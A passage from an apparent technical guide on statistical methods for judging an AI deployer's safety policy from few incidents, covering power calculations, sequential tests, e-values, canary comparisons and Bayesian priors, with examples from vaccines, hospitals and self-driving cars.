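It is easier to work with the square root of the count, because its standard deviation is about 1/2 whatever the average is, except when counts are very small. Under the sound policy the square root is centred near √m. A normal distribution has 5% of its values more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the threshold should be at √m + 1.645/2. Under the flawed policy the square root is centred near √(R × m). To leave 80% of its values above the threshold, the threshold has to be 0.842 standard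 deviations below that centre, at √(R × m) − 0.842/2. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives:

m = (2.49 / (2 × (√R − 1)))²

The 2.49 is the sum of 1.645 and 0.842. For a doubling, √R − 1 is 0.414, so m is (2.49 / (2 × 0.414))², or about 9.

The formula is only approximate because incident counts are whole numbers. The table compares it with an exact calculation from the Poisson distribution, which also gives the threshold.

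| Rate ratio | Average under a sound policy (formula) | Average under a sound policy (exact) | Call the policy flawed at | Length of record at 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31 | 30.1 | 40 incidents | 15 years |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 15 incidents | 4.5 years |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 7 incidents | 18 months |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4 incidents | 7 months |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 incidents | 8 weeks |

Small differences in rate take a lot of data to detect. Detecting a 10% rise over the tolerable rate requires a record long enough for a sound policy to average about 650 incidents, which would take the company 325 years. Large differences need far less data, and two incidents can be enough to detect a tenfold rise. At the company's level of use, a one-year test with a threshold of 6 incidents has 80% power only against policies with at least about four times the tolerable rate.

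The length of the record needed also depends on the error rates. If the regulator wants only 1% false alarms and 90% power, detecting a doubling takes nine and a half years instead of four and a half. With 20% false alarms and 80% power, it takes a little over two years, which may be sensible if an alarm leads to an inspection and not a ban. Poor data also lengthens the record needed. If half of all incidents are missing and the rest have a dispersion of 3.1, the original four and a half years become roughly 28.

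The time needed also depends on who has the burden of proof. The table assumes that a policy counts as acceptable until the record shows otherwise. If the company instead has to show that its rate is below 2 incidents a year, and its true rate is 1, an exact test with the same error rates takes nearly ten years. The rate ratio is still 2, but a safer policy produces incidents more slowly, so collecting enough of them takes longer.

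The RAND study also puts the burden of proof on the cars. Young criticises it, along with studies by Mobileye and Volvo, for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Young instead uses an exact method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes, and finds that fleets in California, the United States and China would need to drive only millions of miles.

The criticism is right about small counts, but it does not explain most of the gap. A test for a 20% improvement involves about 100 deaths, enough for the normal distribution to work fairly well. The square-root formula gives 12.7 billion miles for 80% power, slightly more than RAND's 11 billion. The gap probably comes mainly from how much safer the cars are supposed to be. Young tests cars against a goal of almost no fatal crashes, and a large difference from human drivers takes far fewer miles to show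 than a 20% one.

### Comparing two policies

Sometimes nobody has stated a tolerable rate, and the question is whether one policy leads to more incidents than another. A company might compare two products, or its record before and after it changed a rule. Neither true rate is known, and chance affects both counts.

Suppose the two policies have equal exposure. If their rates are the same, each incident is equally likely to fall under either one, like a coin toss. If the company with 5 incidents has a competitor with 2, the comparison is weak evidence that the first company's policy is worse, because seven coin tosses produce five or more heads 23% of the time. With four incidents in total, even a split of 4 to 0 has a chance of 1 in 16, or 6%, and is not significant at the 5% level. A split of 5 to 0 has a chance of 3%, which is significant. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*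 (2020) found that a test of the ratio between two rates still gives sensible P values when one group has no events. The more familiar Wald test fails in that case because it needs an estimate of the variance.

Both counts in the comparison vary, which doubles the variance in the square-root method and therefore doubles the required average. Detecting a twofold difference takes about 18 incidents under the better policy and 36 under the worse one, or 54 in total. An exact test needs about 58. The formula for equal groups in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, which uses the counts themselves instead of their square roots, gives about 56 at the same error rates.

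At 2 incidents a year, the company would take nine years to record 18. If it changed its release rule to halve its incident rate from 4 a year to 2, it would therefore need nine years of records from before the change and nine from after to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement.

More exposure under one policy can partly make up for less under the other. If the comparison policy has ten times as much exposure, the suspected policy needs a little over five years instead of nine. An industry-wide average can therefore be a useful comparison if the other companies' products and customers are similar.

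The benchmark for human driving draws on an unusually large amount of data, nearly 3 trillion miles a year in the US, so chance hardly affects it. Kalra and Paddock still advise treating it as uncertain. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and minor crashes go unreported. Data from more miles would not correct a benchmark that is out of date or measures something different from the test.

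### How much one incident can show

A single serious incident often leads people to conclude that a policy has failed. The likelihood ratio limits how far the count alone can support that conclusion. For k incidents it is:

likelihood ratio = R^k × e^(−m × (R − 1))

The second factor, which accounts for elapsed time, is never above 1, so one incident can multiply the odds that a policy is flawed by at most the rate ratio. If the suspected rate is twice the tolerable rate, a first incident at most doubles the odds, however severe it was.

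The limit is higher when a flawed policy would cause catastrophes much more often. Suppose a sound policy leads to one catastrophe per century, and one happens in the first year. The likelihood ratio in favor of a flawed policy is just under 2 if the suspected rate is two per century, and about 37 if it is one per year. The regulator should have grounds for suspecting the higher rate before the catastrophe, because choosing a rate afterwards to fit the event will overstate the evidence. The limit applies only to evidence from the number of incidents. An investigation may find that staff ignored warnings or skipped a required test, which can be much stronger evidence than the incident alone.

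The longer the period in which only one incident occurs, the weaker that incident is as evidence against the policy. In the company's case, one incident in the first week almost doubles the odds of a flaw. One incident in a little over four months leaves the odds unchanged. One incident in a whole year divides the odds by about 3.7, because a flawed policy would usually have had more. A clean record becomes stronger evidence for the policy as time passes. After about two months, it shifts the odds as much as one incident in that time would, in the opposite direction, and after that it shifts them more.

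Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out the same comparison for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make an AI model produce harmful output. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, one half the other, and measures evidence in bits. One bit doubles or halves the odds, two bits change them by a factor of 4, and so on. These are Kaur's results for a set of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench:

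| Higher of the two harm rates | Evidence from no harmful outputs | Evidence from one harmful output | Rate that one harmful output supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 bits | 2.77 bits | Lower |
| 1 in 200 | 1.88 bits | 0.88 bits | Lower |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 bits | 0.63 bits | Higher |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 bits | 0.96 bits | Higher |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 bits | 0.996 bits | Higher |

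A test with no harmful outputs always supports the lower harm rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds by a factor of almost 14. Even a single harmful output supports the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would average about 5. If the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, a clean result provides almost no evidence because both models would nearly always pass. One harmful output then provides close to 1 bit of evidence for the higher rate, which is the limit when that rate is twice the lower one. A clean result and a single harmful output provide equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 1 in 750. This crossover rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

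The table assumes that the prompts are independent trials, which is doubtful when many of them are variations on the same template. Kaur also separates the harm rate from whether a model can produce a certain output at all. One reproducible example largely settles whether it can, provided the procedure rarely gives false positives, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it can't. So a single example may be enough to show a breach of a policy that forbids a capability, while showing a breach of a policy that sets a maximum rate requires a count of incidents.

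### Why a non-significant result does not clear a policy

The company's 5 incidents in one year fell just short of statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval, which contains every rate that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject, runs from 1.6 to 11.7 incidents a year. That range is wide enough to include the tolerable rate of 2, the suspected rate of 4, and a rate nearly six times the tolerable one.

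Tests of AI models have the same weakness. Kaur calculated that eight sets of test prompts and questions had between 15% and 59% power to detect a halving of the harm rate, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Several of these tests would usually find no significant difference between two models even if one were twice as safe as the other. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. At those harm rates, the two models would produce about 55 harmful outputs in total, close to the 54 incidents needed to compare two policies.

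To show that a policy is acceptable, the regulator has to test that claim directly. The test needs a margin, which is an incident rate high enough that the regulator would want to rule it out. The policy passes only if the record rules out rates at or above the margin. Kalra and Paddock suggest this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, for deciding whether self-driving cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers.

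Suppose the regulator sets the margin at 4 incidents a year and collects five years of data. A policy with the tolerable rate would average 10 incidents in that time, and one at the margin would average 20. The regulator can then commit to these rules in advance:

- With 16 or more incidents, the rate is above 2 a year and the policy is flawed.
- With 12 or fewer, the rate is below 4 a year.
- With 13 to 15, the record supports neither conclusion.

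Each of the first two conclusions has an error rate of at most 5%. A policy with a rate of 4 a year would reach 16 incidents 84% of the time, and a sound policy with a rate of 2 would stay at 12 or below 79% of the time. Even after five years, the sound policy has a 16% chance of an inconclusive result. Passing shows only that the rate is below 4, so a flawed policy with a rate of 2.5 a year could easily pass. Ruling out a smaller excess requires a lower margin and a much longer record.

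## Testing a record while it grows

A one-time test makes the regulator wait for the complete record, which would take 4.5 years in the company's case. Few regulators would ignore a run of early incidents for that long. A sequential test lets them check the record as often as they like without raising the stated false-alarm rate. It is also faster on average, taking roughly half as long in this example.

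### Repeated looks and convenient starting points

An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the regulator uses it once. Suppose the regulator repeats the test after every incident, and calls the policy flawed if a sound policy would have less than a 5% chance of leading to that many incidents so soon. One incident in the first nine days would be enough, as would two in the first nine weeks, three in just under five months, or five in the first 359 days. A sound policy has about a 5% chance of meeting each of these conditions, but a 15% chance of meeting at least one such condition within a year. The chance is 18% after two years and keeps rising. A regulator who never stops checking will eventually call every sound policy flawed. Lindon and Malek (2020) call this sampling to a foregone conclusion in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*.

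The inflation in false alarms is worse when data arrive quickly. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated two streams of measurements with no difference between them and tested for a difference after every new pair, up to 5,000 pairs. In 100 runs, two standard tests set to a 5% false-alarm rate raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while a sequential test raised none.

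Starting the count at a cluster has a similar effect, because the critic has in effect looked at every possible starting date and picked the worst. In July 2014, three passenger planes crashed within eight days. Significance's *another tragic cluster but how surprised should we be* put the chance of at least three crashes in any particular eight-day window at about 1 in 1,000, based on 91 crashes in ten years. But nobody had picked that window in advance. The statistician David Spiegelhalter calculated that the chance of a cluster this large somewhere in a ten-year period was about six in ten, according to BBC's *How odd is a cluster of plane crashes?*

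The regulator should start the count on a date that does not depend on the incidents, such as the day of release. If a cluster of incidents prompted the test, the count should start after the cluster. A sound policy with 2 incidents a year has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of three or more incidents in a particular month, but about a one in five chance that three fall within a month of each other at some point in ten years. Suppose the company has six months without incidents and then three incidents in a month. The record is 2.5 times more probable under a flawed policy than under a sound one if the count starts with the six months, and 6.8 times more probable if it starts at the first incident.

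### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known sequential test, the sequential probability ratio test, for military equipment during the Second World War and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The test tracks the likelihood ratio as data arrive and stops when the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit. The two error rates determine both limits.

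Suppose the regulator accepts false alarms on 5% of sound policies and misses on 20% of flawed ones. If the test stops when the ratio reaches an upper limit of 16, the records that stop it there are 16 times as probable under a flawed policy as under a sound one. Flawed policies will produce such records 80% of the time, so sound policies will produce them 80% / 16 = 5% of the time. The test will clear the other 20% of flawed policies and 95% of sound ones, so by the same reasoning the lower limit is 20% / 95%, or 0.21.

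In the company's case the likelihood ratio is 2^k × e^(−m), where k is the number of incidents so far and m is the number expected so far under the tolerable rate. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln 2 turns the two limits into straight lines:

call the policy flawed if k ≥ 4 + 1.44m

call the policy sound if k ≤ 1.44m − 2.25

Between the lines, the regulator keeps watching. Since m grows by 2 a year, the limits for the company are as follows.

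| Time since the count began | Expected under the tolerable rate | Call the policy sound at | Keep watching at | Call the policy flawed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | Not yet possible | 0 to 5 | 6 or more |
| 1 year | 2 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 18 months | 3 | 2 or fewer | 3 to 8 | 9 or more |
| 2 years | 4 | 3 or fewer | 4 to 9 | 10 or more |
| 3 years | 6 | 6 or fewer | 7 to 12 | 13 or more |
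| 5 years | 10 | 12 or fewer | 13 to 18 | 19 or more |

With 5 incidents after one year, the regulator keeps watching. If all five had happened in the first four months, the count would have crossed the upper line at the fifth. Three more incidents in the next four and a half months would be enough to call the policy flawed, and eighteen months without another would be enough to call it sound. From this point, a flawed policy would cross the upper line about 96% of the time and a sound one about 20%. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5% because few sound policies have such a bad first year.

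### How long the test takes

The average wait is the average change in the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by the end of the test, divided by its average change per year. Under a flawed policy, the logarithm rises by an average of 4 × ln 2 − 2, or 0.77, a year. The test ends near ln 16 = 2.77 in 80% of cases and near ln 0.21 = −1.56 in the other 20%, for an average of 1.91. Dividing 1.91 by 0.77 gives about 2.5 years. Under a sound policy, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.61 a year and ends at an average of −1.34, which takes about 2.2 years. The one-time test takes 4.5 years under either policy.

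These averages are slightly too low. Each incident doubles the ratio, so the ratio usually jumps past 16 instead of landing on it. Correcting for this raises the estimated average wait under a flawed policy to about 2.7 years and lowers the false-alarm rate to about 4%.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with equal or lower error rates can have a shorter average wait under either policy, but their proof covers only a choice between two exact rates, here 2 and 4 incidents a year. The test takes longest when the true rate is 2.9, because the expected count then runs parallel to the two lines. The average wait at that rate is a little over three years, which is still shorter than the one-time test. But 2.9 is above the tolerable rate, and the test would classify this policy as sound about two times in three. "Sound" here means that the record looks more like 2 incidents a year than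 4, so a regulator who cares about a rate of 3 has to design the test around 3 and wait longer.

The wait also varies a lot between cases. Armitage, in *Sequential Analysis*, calls this a potentially serious drawback and notes Wald's suggestion of stopping at some large sample size and taking whichever decision then fits better. Stopping the test early changes the error rates, so the regulator has to set the cut-off in advance and recalculate the limits.

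Hospital regulators also have to judge institutions by a small number of deaths. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a version of Wald's test to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts, adjusting for how ill the patients were. The test was designed to detect hospitals where the odds of dying within 30 days were at least twice those expected, with 5% false alarms and 10% misses. Across 83 yearly hospital records, it raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's own reports had identified five at two hospitals. The state's classification is also a statistical judgment and could be wrong.

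### When nobody can name the suspected rate

Wald's test requires the regulator to choose a single suspected rate, and that choice affects how soon the test stops. If the regulator suspects a doubling, even four incidents in the first week would leave the likelihood ratio just short of 16. A regulator who had suspected a tenfold rate would have stopped at the second incident.

Vaccine regulators rarely know in advance how much a vaccine might raise the risk of a side effect. The maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, avoids the problem by using whichever higher rate fits the record best at each moment. That rate is simply the observed one, so the rate ratio R becomes k/m. Putting this into the formula for the likelihood ratio and taking the logarithm gives:

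log likelihood ratio = m − k + k × ln(k/m)

The formula applies when k is greater than m. Otherwise the value is 0, because the record shows no sign of a raised rate. The regulator calls the policy flawed if the value reaches a critical limit, and stops watching when m reaches a maximum set in advance. The critical limit has to allow for repeated testing and for choosing the best-fitting rate.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used this test in its Vaccine Safety Datalink, which receives weekly data from electronic health records. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) calculates exact limits and error rates for the test and examines a rule that forbids any signal before a minimum number of events. Without such a rule, a single early event can trigger a signal. In the company's case, one incident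 in the first two days would trigger one.

These results assume a 5% false-alarm rate and surveillance that ends at 20 expected events, which would take the company ten years. The waits are averages over the cases in which the test raises an alarm, converted to months at 2 expected incidents a year.

| True rate ratio | Power, no minimum | Power, minimum of 3 | Power, minimum of 6 | Wait, no minimum | Wait, minimum of 3 | Wait, minimum of 6 |
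|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45% | 49% | 53% | 52 months | 52 months | 54 months |
| 2 | 92% | 94% | 95% | 42 months | 40 months | 39 months |
| 3 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 16 months | 15 months | 16 months |
| 4 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 8 months | 8 months | 10 months |

The test is good at detecting a doubling within ten years, but it misses a 50% rise more than half the time if there is no minimum. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise, the company would have to continue surveillance through about 50 expected events, which would take 25 years.

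Requiring a few events before any signal can improve both power and speed. The earliest alarms use up part of the 5% false-alarm allowance, so ruling them out lets the regulator lower the limit for all later alarms, from 3.63 to 3.18 with a minimum of four events. If the event rate is twice what was expected, a minimum of six is slightly faster than three. If it is four times what was expected, six is too many, because the problem would already be clear before the sixth event. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six, and suggest four for anyone who wants a single number. The regulator still has to count events from the first use of the product, because early events count towards the minimum.

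For the company's 5 incidents in one year, the formula gives 2 − 5 + 5 × ln 2.5, or 1.58, which is well below 3.18, so the regulator keeps watching. Six incidents would give 2.59 and seven would give 3.77, so it takes seven incidents in one year to reach the threshold, the same number as in Wald's test. The two tests differ more when incidents cluster in a short period. Four incidents in just under five months would reach the MaxSPRT threshold, because the best-fitting rate for that record is about five times the tolerable one.

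In exchange for this flexibility, MaxSPRT has no lower line, so a sound policy stays under surveillance until the maximum. Kulldorff and Silva consider this the least important drawback for vaccines, since extending surveillance costs little once the system is running, while finding a problem a few weeks earlier can spare many people. The same is probably true of AI systems already in wide use, but less so if the company has to keep a restriction in place until the regulator reaches a verdict, because the restriction then lasts until the maximum even when the policy is sound.

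### E-values and stopping at any moment

MaxSPRT requires the regulator to set a maximum amount of data in advance, and Wald's test requires it to stop at whichever line the count crosses first. A regulator may be unable to follow these rules because it runs out of money, receives an unexpected extra year of data, or has to answer to parliament at short notice. An anytime-valid test keeps its stated false-alarm rate whenever the regulator stops, and for whatever reason.

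Such tests use e-values, which are measures of evidence that are never negative and average at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio for a fixed suspected rate is an example. Under a sound policy, the company's ratio after one year is 0.14 with probability 13.5%, 0.27 with probability 27.1%, and so on. The average of all the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 1.

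Suppose a critic starts with $1 and bets against the policy at odds that are fair if the policy is sound. The critic's money rises with each incident and falls in periods without incidents. If the policy is sound, no betting system or choice of when to stop can make a profit on average, so the critic's chance of ever having $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, the critic could plan to stop on reaching $20 and would have more than $1 on average.

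The regulator can therefore call the policy flawed whenever the e-value reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the policy. That limit holds even if the regulator looks at the record before deciding whether to continue. The regulator can also resume an inconclusive test later from the e-value already reached.

With a suspected doubling, the e-value reaches 20 when k is at least 4.32 + 1.44m, slightly above Wald's upper line. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, give a version that does not need a single suspected rate. The critic in effect divides the $1 among bets on many rates. One setting of their formula is:

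e-value = k! × e^m / (1 + m)^(k + 1)

For 5 incidents in a year, this is 120 × 7.39 / 729, or 1.2, compared with 4.3 when all the money is on a doubling. Most of the bets were on rates that fit badly, including rates below the tolerable one. Someone who cares only about high rates could leave out the bets below the tolerable rate and lose less.

The added flexibility raises the number of incidents that the regulator needs at the end of the first year:

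| Test | Incidents in year one needed to call the policy flawed | What the regulator has to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| One-time test | 6 | A single look at the end of the year |
| Wald's test | 7 | A suspected rate, and stopping at either line |
| MaxSPRT | 7 | A maximum length and a minimum number of incidents |
| E-value for a doubling | 8 | A suspected rate |
| E-value spread over many rates | 9 | How to spread the bets |

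The other drawback of an anytime-valid test is that it may never end. Lindon and Kallus prove that their test will eventually detect any lasting difference from the tolerable rate, but this can take a long time if the difference is small. In the long run, the company's e-value would multiply by about 2.2 each year for a policy with twice the tolerable rate, but grow by only about 1% a year for a policy 10% above it. If the policy is sound, the test has at least a 95% chance of running forever. Lindon and colleagues dealt with this in software testing by adding a second rule, which ends the test once the data show that any difference is too small to matter.

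Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on the probability that the next output will contain a failure substantially different from any seen so far. The limit stays valid even if the developer uses the results to decide when to stop testing, as developers usually do. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), nobody had yet used such methods to judge whether an organisation has enough evidence to govern its systems.

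### Running old and new versions side by side

All the tests described so far compare a record with an expected number of incidents. That number is hard to estimate when use changes from hour to hour. Software companies often avoid the problem with a canary test, in which they randomly assign some users to a new version and keep a comparable group on the old one. Both versions then run at the same time, under the same conditions.

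Lindon and Malek trace the idea to an experiment that Wald described in 1947. Testers fired the original and modified versions of a firearm at the same moment to find out whether the modification made it more accurate. Gusts changed the chance of a hit from shot to shot but affected both weapons equally.

The same cancellation works for incidents. Suppose half of all users have the new version. If both versions have the same incident rate, the next incident is equally likely to come from either. If the new version has twice the rate, the next incident comes from it with probability 2/3. With a tenth of users on the new version, the probability is 10% if the rates are equal and 18% if the new version's rate is double. These probabilities are the same at busy and quiet times because the total level of use cancels out, so the company needs to know only how it divided the users.

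The comparison is then a series of coin tosses, and an e-value can track it. A simple e-value spreads its bets evenly over every share of incidents the new version might cause. If the first n incidents all come from the same version, this e-value is 2^n / (n + 1), which passes 20 at the eighth incident. A one-time test that, like this e-value, looks for a difference in either direction would need only six in a row.

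Netflix uses tests of this kind to catch faulty updates. Lindon and Malek describe a bug that affected about 60% of devices, which the test detected in less than a second from a drop in the number of videos that started successfully. In another case, reported by Lindon and colleagues, the test took about 11 seconds to detect the problem, while the company's earlier method would have needed at least 30 minutes. The tests can also use rarer events, such as customer support calls. Lindon and Kallus describe a code change that was meant to speed up playback but made it crash, which showed up almost immediately as a rise in these calls.

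These tests are fast because a streaming service records a huge number of events. A company with a few serious incidents a year would need years to compare two versions by those incidents alone, so a canary test of an AI system has to count more common events. The test also shows only whether the new version is worse than the old one. If both versions have incidents at twice the tolerable rate, the incidents will split evenly between them and the test will not detect a problem. Changes cancel out of the comparison only if they affect both groups in the same proportion. If the new version attracts riskier uses, the comparison still shows a real difference between the versions, but the company will need other evidence to explain it.

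### What can go wrong

#### A wrong baseline

A sequential test corrects for checking the record repeatedly, but not for using the wrong expected number of incidents. If the company's use grows by half and the regulator does not notice, the chance that Wald's test wrongly flags a sound policy as flawed rises from about 4% to about 40%.

Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured this problem in US health records from the 2009–2010 swine flu vaccination campaign. They chose 93 conditions that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe, so that every alarm would be false. Each month they checked whether vaccinated people had more of these conditions than expected. With the previous year's patients as the baseline, ordinary tests raised false alarms for 28.0% of the conditions. Correcting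 only for repeated looks, using MaxSPRT, reduced this to 18.3%, so most of the excess came from the baseline.

The researchers then used the other harmless conditions to estimate how far off the baseline tended to be, and raised the alarm threshold accordingly. Combined with MaxSPRT, this brought the false-alarm rate down to 5.4%. They also tried a different baseline, comparing the four weeks after vaccination with other periods in the same people's lives. Without any correction, this produced false alarms for only 4.3% of conditions, about as few as the first baseline did after all its adjustments.

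A regulator of AI systems could borrow the first method by tracking events that the safety policy cannot affect, such as complaints about billing. If these also rise above their expected number, the likely cause is a change in use or reporting.

#### Delayed reports

Late reports can lead a sequential test to clear a flawed policy too soon. Under Wald's test, the company's policy passes after about nine months without an incident, and a flawed policy has only a 4% chance of going that long without one. But if every report takes six months to arrive, nine months without a report covers just over three months of the policy's use, and a flawed policy has a 33% chance of passing.

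An analyst can prevent this by leaving out the most recent months of both incidents and exposure. In vaccine surveillance, Kulldorff and Silva count events by the date the person received the product, and leave out recent recipients until the period in which a side effect could appear has passed. This keeps the error rates correct but delays every verdict by the length of that period. When harms are very slow to appear, the delay defeats the purpose of a sequential test. Armitage gives the example of a social policy whose effects nobody can assess for five years.

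If the regulator starts checking only after the system has been in use for a while, the first check covers a batch of past data and needs different limits. Kulldorff and Silva provide these limits, but find no good reason to delay on purpose.

#### A policy that changes during the test

Good years can delay the detection of a later decline. Suppose an anytime-valid test has run for three years and the company has had 6 incidents, as expected under the tolerable rate. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.16. If the company loosens its release rule and the incident rate doubles, the ratio has to climb back to 1 before it counts as evidence against the policy, which takes more than two years on average.

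Hospitals prevent this with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which tracks the logarithm of the likelihood ratio but resets it to zero whenever it would become negative. *Severe head injury in children* used such a chart to look for a doubling in the odds of death among children in intensive care, and reset it for this reason. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* notes that the method is good at detecting small, persistent changes.

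Because the chart keeps resetting, it will eventually raise a false alarm even if the policy stays sound. Its performance therefore depends on how often false alarms occur. With a limit of 20 on the likelihood ratio, the company's chart would raise a false alarm about every 35 years and take about three years to detect a doubling. A lower limit would shorten the detection time but cause more false alarms.

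If the company announces a new release rule after the fifth incident, those five incidents are evidence about the old policy, and the new one needs its own count. But a company could then avoid every verdict by announcing a new policy whenever the count neared the upper line. The regulator can prevent this by stating in advance which changes are large enough to start a new count, and by keeping a second count that continues through every change. The second count tests how well the company manages safety across its policies.

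## Updating beliefs on a few incidents

The tests described so far control how often a regulator reaches a wrong verdict, but they don't give the probability that this company's policy is flawed. That calculation requires a prior, and with only 5 incidents the prior can matter more than the record. A regulator who thought the chance of a flaw was 1% before the bad year should raise it to about 4% afterwards, while one who started at 50% should raise it to about 81%.

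### From prior to posterior

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of a flaw divided by the probability of no flaw:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The likelihood ratio for 5 incidents in a year is 4.3. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 0.48, which is a probability of 0.48 / 1.48, or 32%.

Counting companies gives the same answer. Suppose 1,000 companies resemble this one, and 100 of them have flawed policies. In a typical year, about 16 of those 100 companies and 32 of the 900 with sound policies have exactly 5 incidents. So about a third of the companies with exactly 5 incidents have a flawed policy. Most have a sound one, even though this record is much more likely under a flawed policy, because sound policies are nine times as common.

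The posterior after one year is the prior for the next.

| Prior | After 5 incidents in year one | After 2 more in year two | After 5 more in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 32% | 21% | 68% |
| 50% | 81% | 70% | 95% |

A second bad year would convince most people who already had any serious doubts about the policy. Someone who began by thinking there was a 1% chance it was flawed would need much more evidence. If the policy is flawed, that person would take about six years, on average, to reach even odds.

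### Letting the rate take any value

So far the company's rate has been either 2 or 4 incidents a year. To allow for any rate, the regulator needs a prior that spreads its probability over all of them. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, because it makes the arithmetic simple. Two numbers, a and b, fix its shape, and the prior probability of a rate λ is proportional to:

λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

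The probability of k incidents in t years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives λ^(a + k − 1) × e^(−(b + t)λ), which is another gamma distribution. The updating rule is therefore to add the incidents to a and the years to b:

(a, b) becomes (a + k, b + t), and the average rate becomes (a + k) / (b + t)

A gamma prior thus works like an earlier record of *a* incidents in *b* years. When *a* is a whole number, the probability that the rate is above 2 equals the probability that a Poisson count with an average of 2 × (*b* + *t*) is at most *a* + *k* − 1.

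Suppose the company's defender bases a prior on an earlier product that had 4 incidents in 4 years, so a = 4 and b = 4. A critic thinks the new product is riskier and expects about 4 incidents a year, but treats this guess as worth only half a year of data, so a = 2 and b = 0.5. Both priors are reasonable. The table shows how they change if the company has 5 incidents in the first year and 4 in every later year.

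| Years of record | Incidents so far | Defender's estimate of the yearly rate | Defender's probability of a flaw | Critic's estimate of the yearly rate | Critic's probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4% | 4.0 | 74% |
| 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 33% | 4.7 | 97% |
| 2 | 9 | 2.2 | 58% | 4.4 | 99% |
| 3 | 13 | 2.4 | 76% | 4.3 | 99% |
| 6 | 25 | 2.9 | 97% | 4.2 | Over 99% |

After the first year, the critic is nearly certain the policy is flawed, and the defender still thinks it is probably sound. It takes six years and 25 incidents before both are at least 95% sure of a flaw. Agreeing on the rate takes far longer. The defender's prior counts as four years of data, so after four years the real record has only half the weight in the defender's estimate. After 20 years, the two estimates would be 3.5 and 4.0 incidents a year.

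### Where a prior can come from

The most concrete source for a prior is the record of similar systems. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests starting from the base rate of harm in the system's own field, since the rate differs between fields such as medical imaging and algorithmic trading, and refining it as incident data come in. The next section shows how to estimate a prior from many operators' records.

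The hard part is deciding how much a similar system's record should count. If the defender thinks the earlier product is only half as relevant, its 4 incidents in 4 years count as 2 in 2 years. The defender still expects an average of 1 incident a year, but after the bad year the probability of a flaw is 61% instead of 33%.

An audit can also supply a likelihood ratio. Suppose auditors find that staff skipped a required test, and that this is three times as common at companies with flawed policies as at companies with sound ones. That finding raises a 10% prior to 25%, and the 5 incidents then raise it to 59%. The regulator can multiply the two ratios only if the audit and the incidents are separate evidence. If the auditors visited because of the incidents and looked harder than usual, the regulator would be counting some of the evidence twice.

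When no comparable record exists, the prior has to come from expert judgment. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, list evidence experts can use, including independent tests, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems. They recommend formal interview methods, which US nuclear risk assessments have used for quantities that nobody could measure well. These methods make a judgment easier to check but don't guarantee that it is correct.

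Experts have been badly wrong about expensive, carefully tested software. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) notes that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Giving any policy a 0% prior probability of being bad would be a mistake, because no number of incidents could change it.

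### Stating only part of a prior

A gamma prior gives a probability for every possible rate, which is far more detail than most experts can justify. A regulator might be able to say only "I am 80% confident that the company has met its target". Many different priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference calculates the posterior for the least favourable of them, so anyone who accepts the statement must be at least as confident in the policy as that posterior implies.

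Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved a theorem that identifies this least favourable prior. The assessor states a target rate ε, the confidence θ that the system meets it, and a floor below which no real system's rate could fall. The claim to support is that the true rate is at most some required limit p, which is higher than the target. The proof has three steps:

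1. Any prior that fits the assessor's statement gives the same posterior confidence as some prior with only three possible rates: one that meets the target, one between the target and the limit, and one above the limit.
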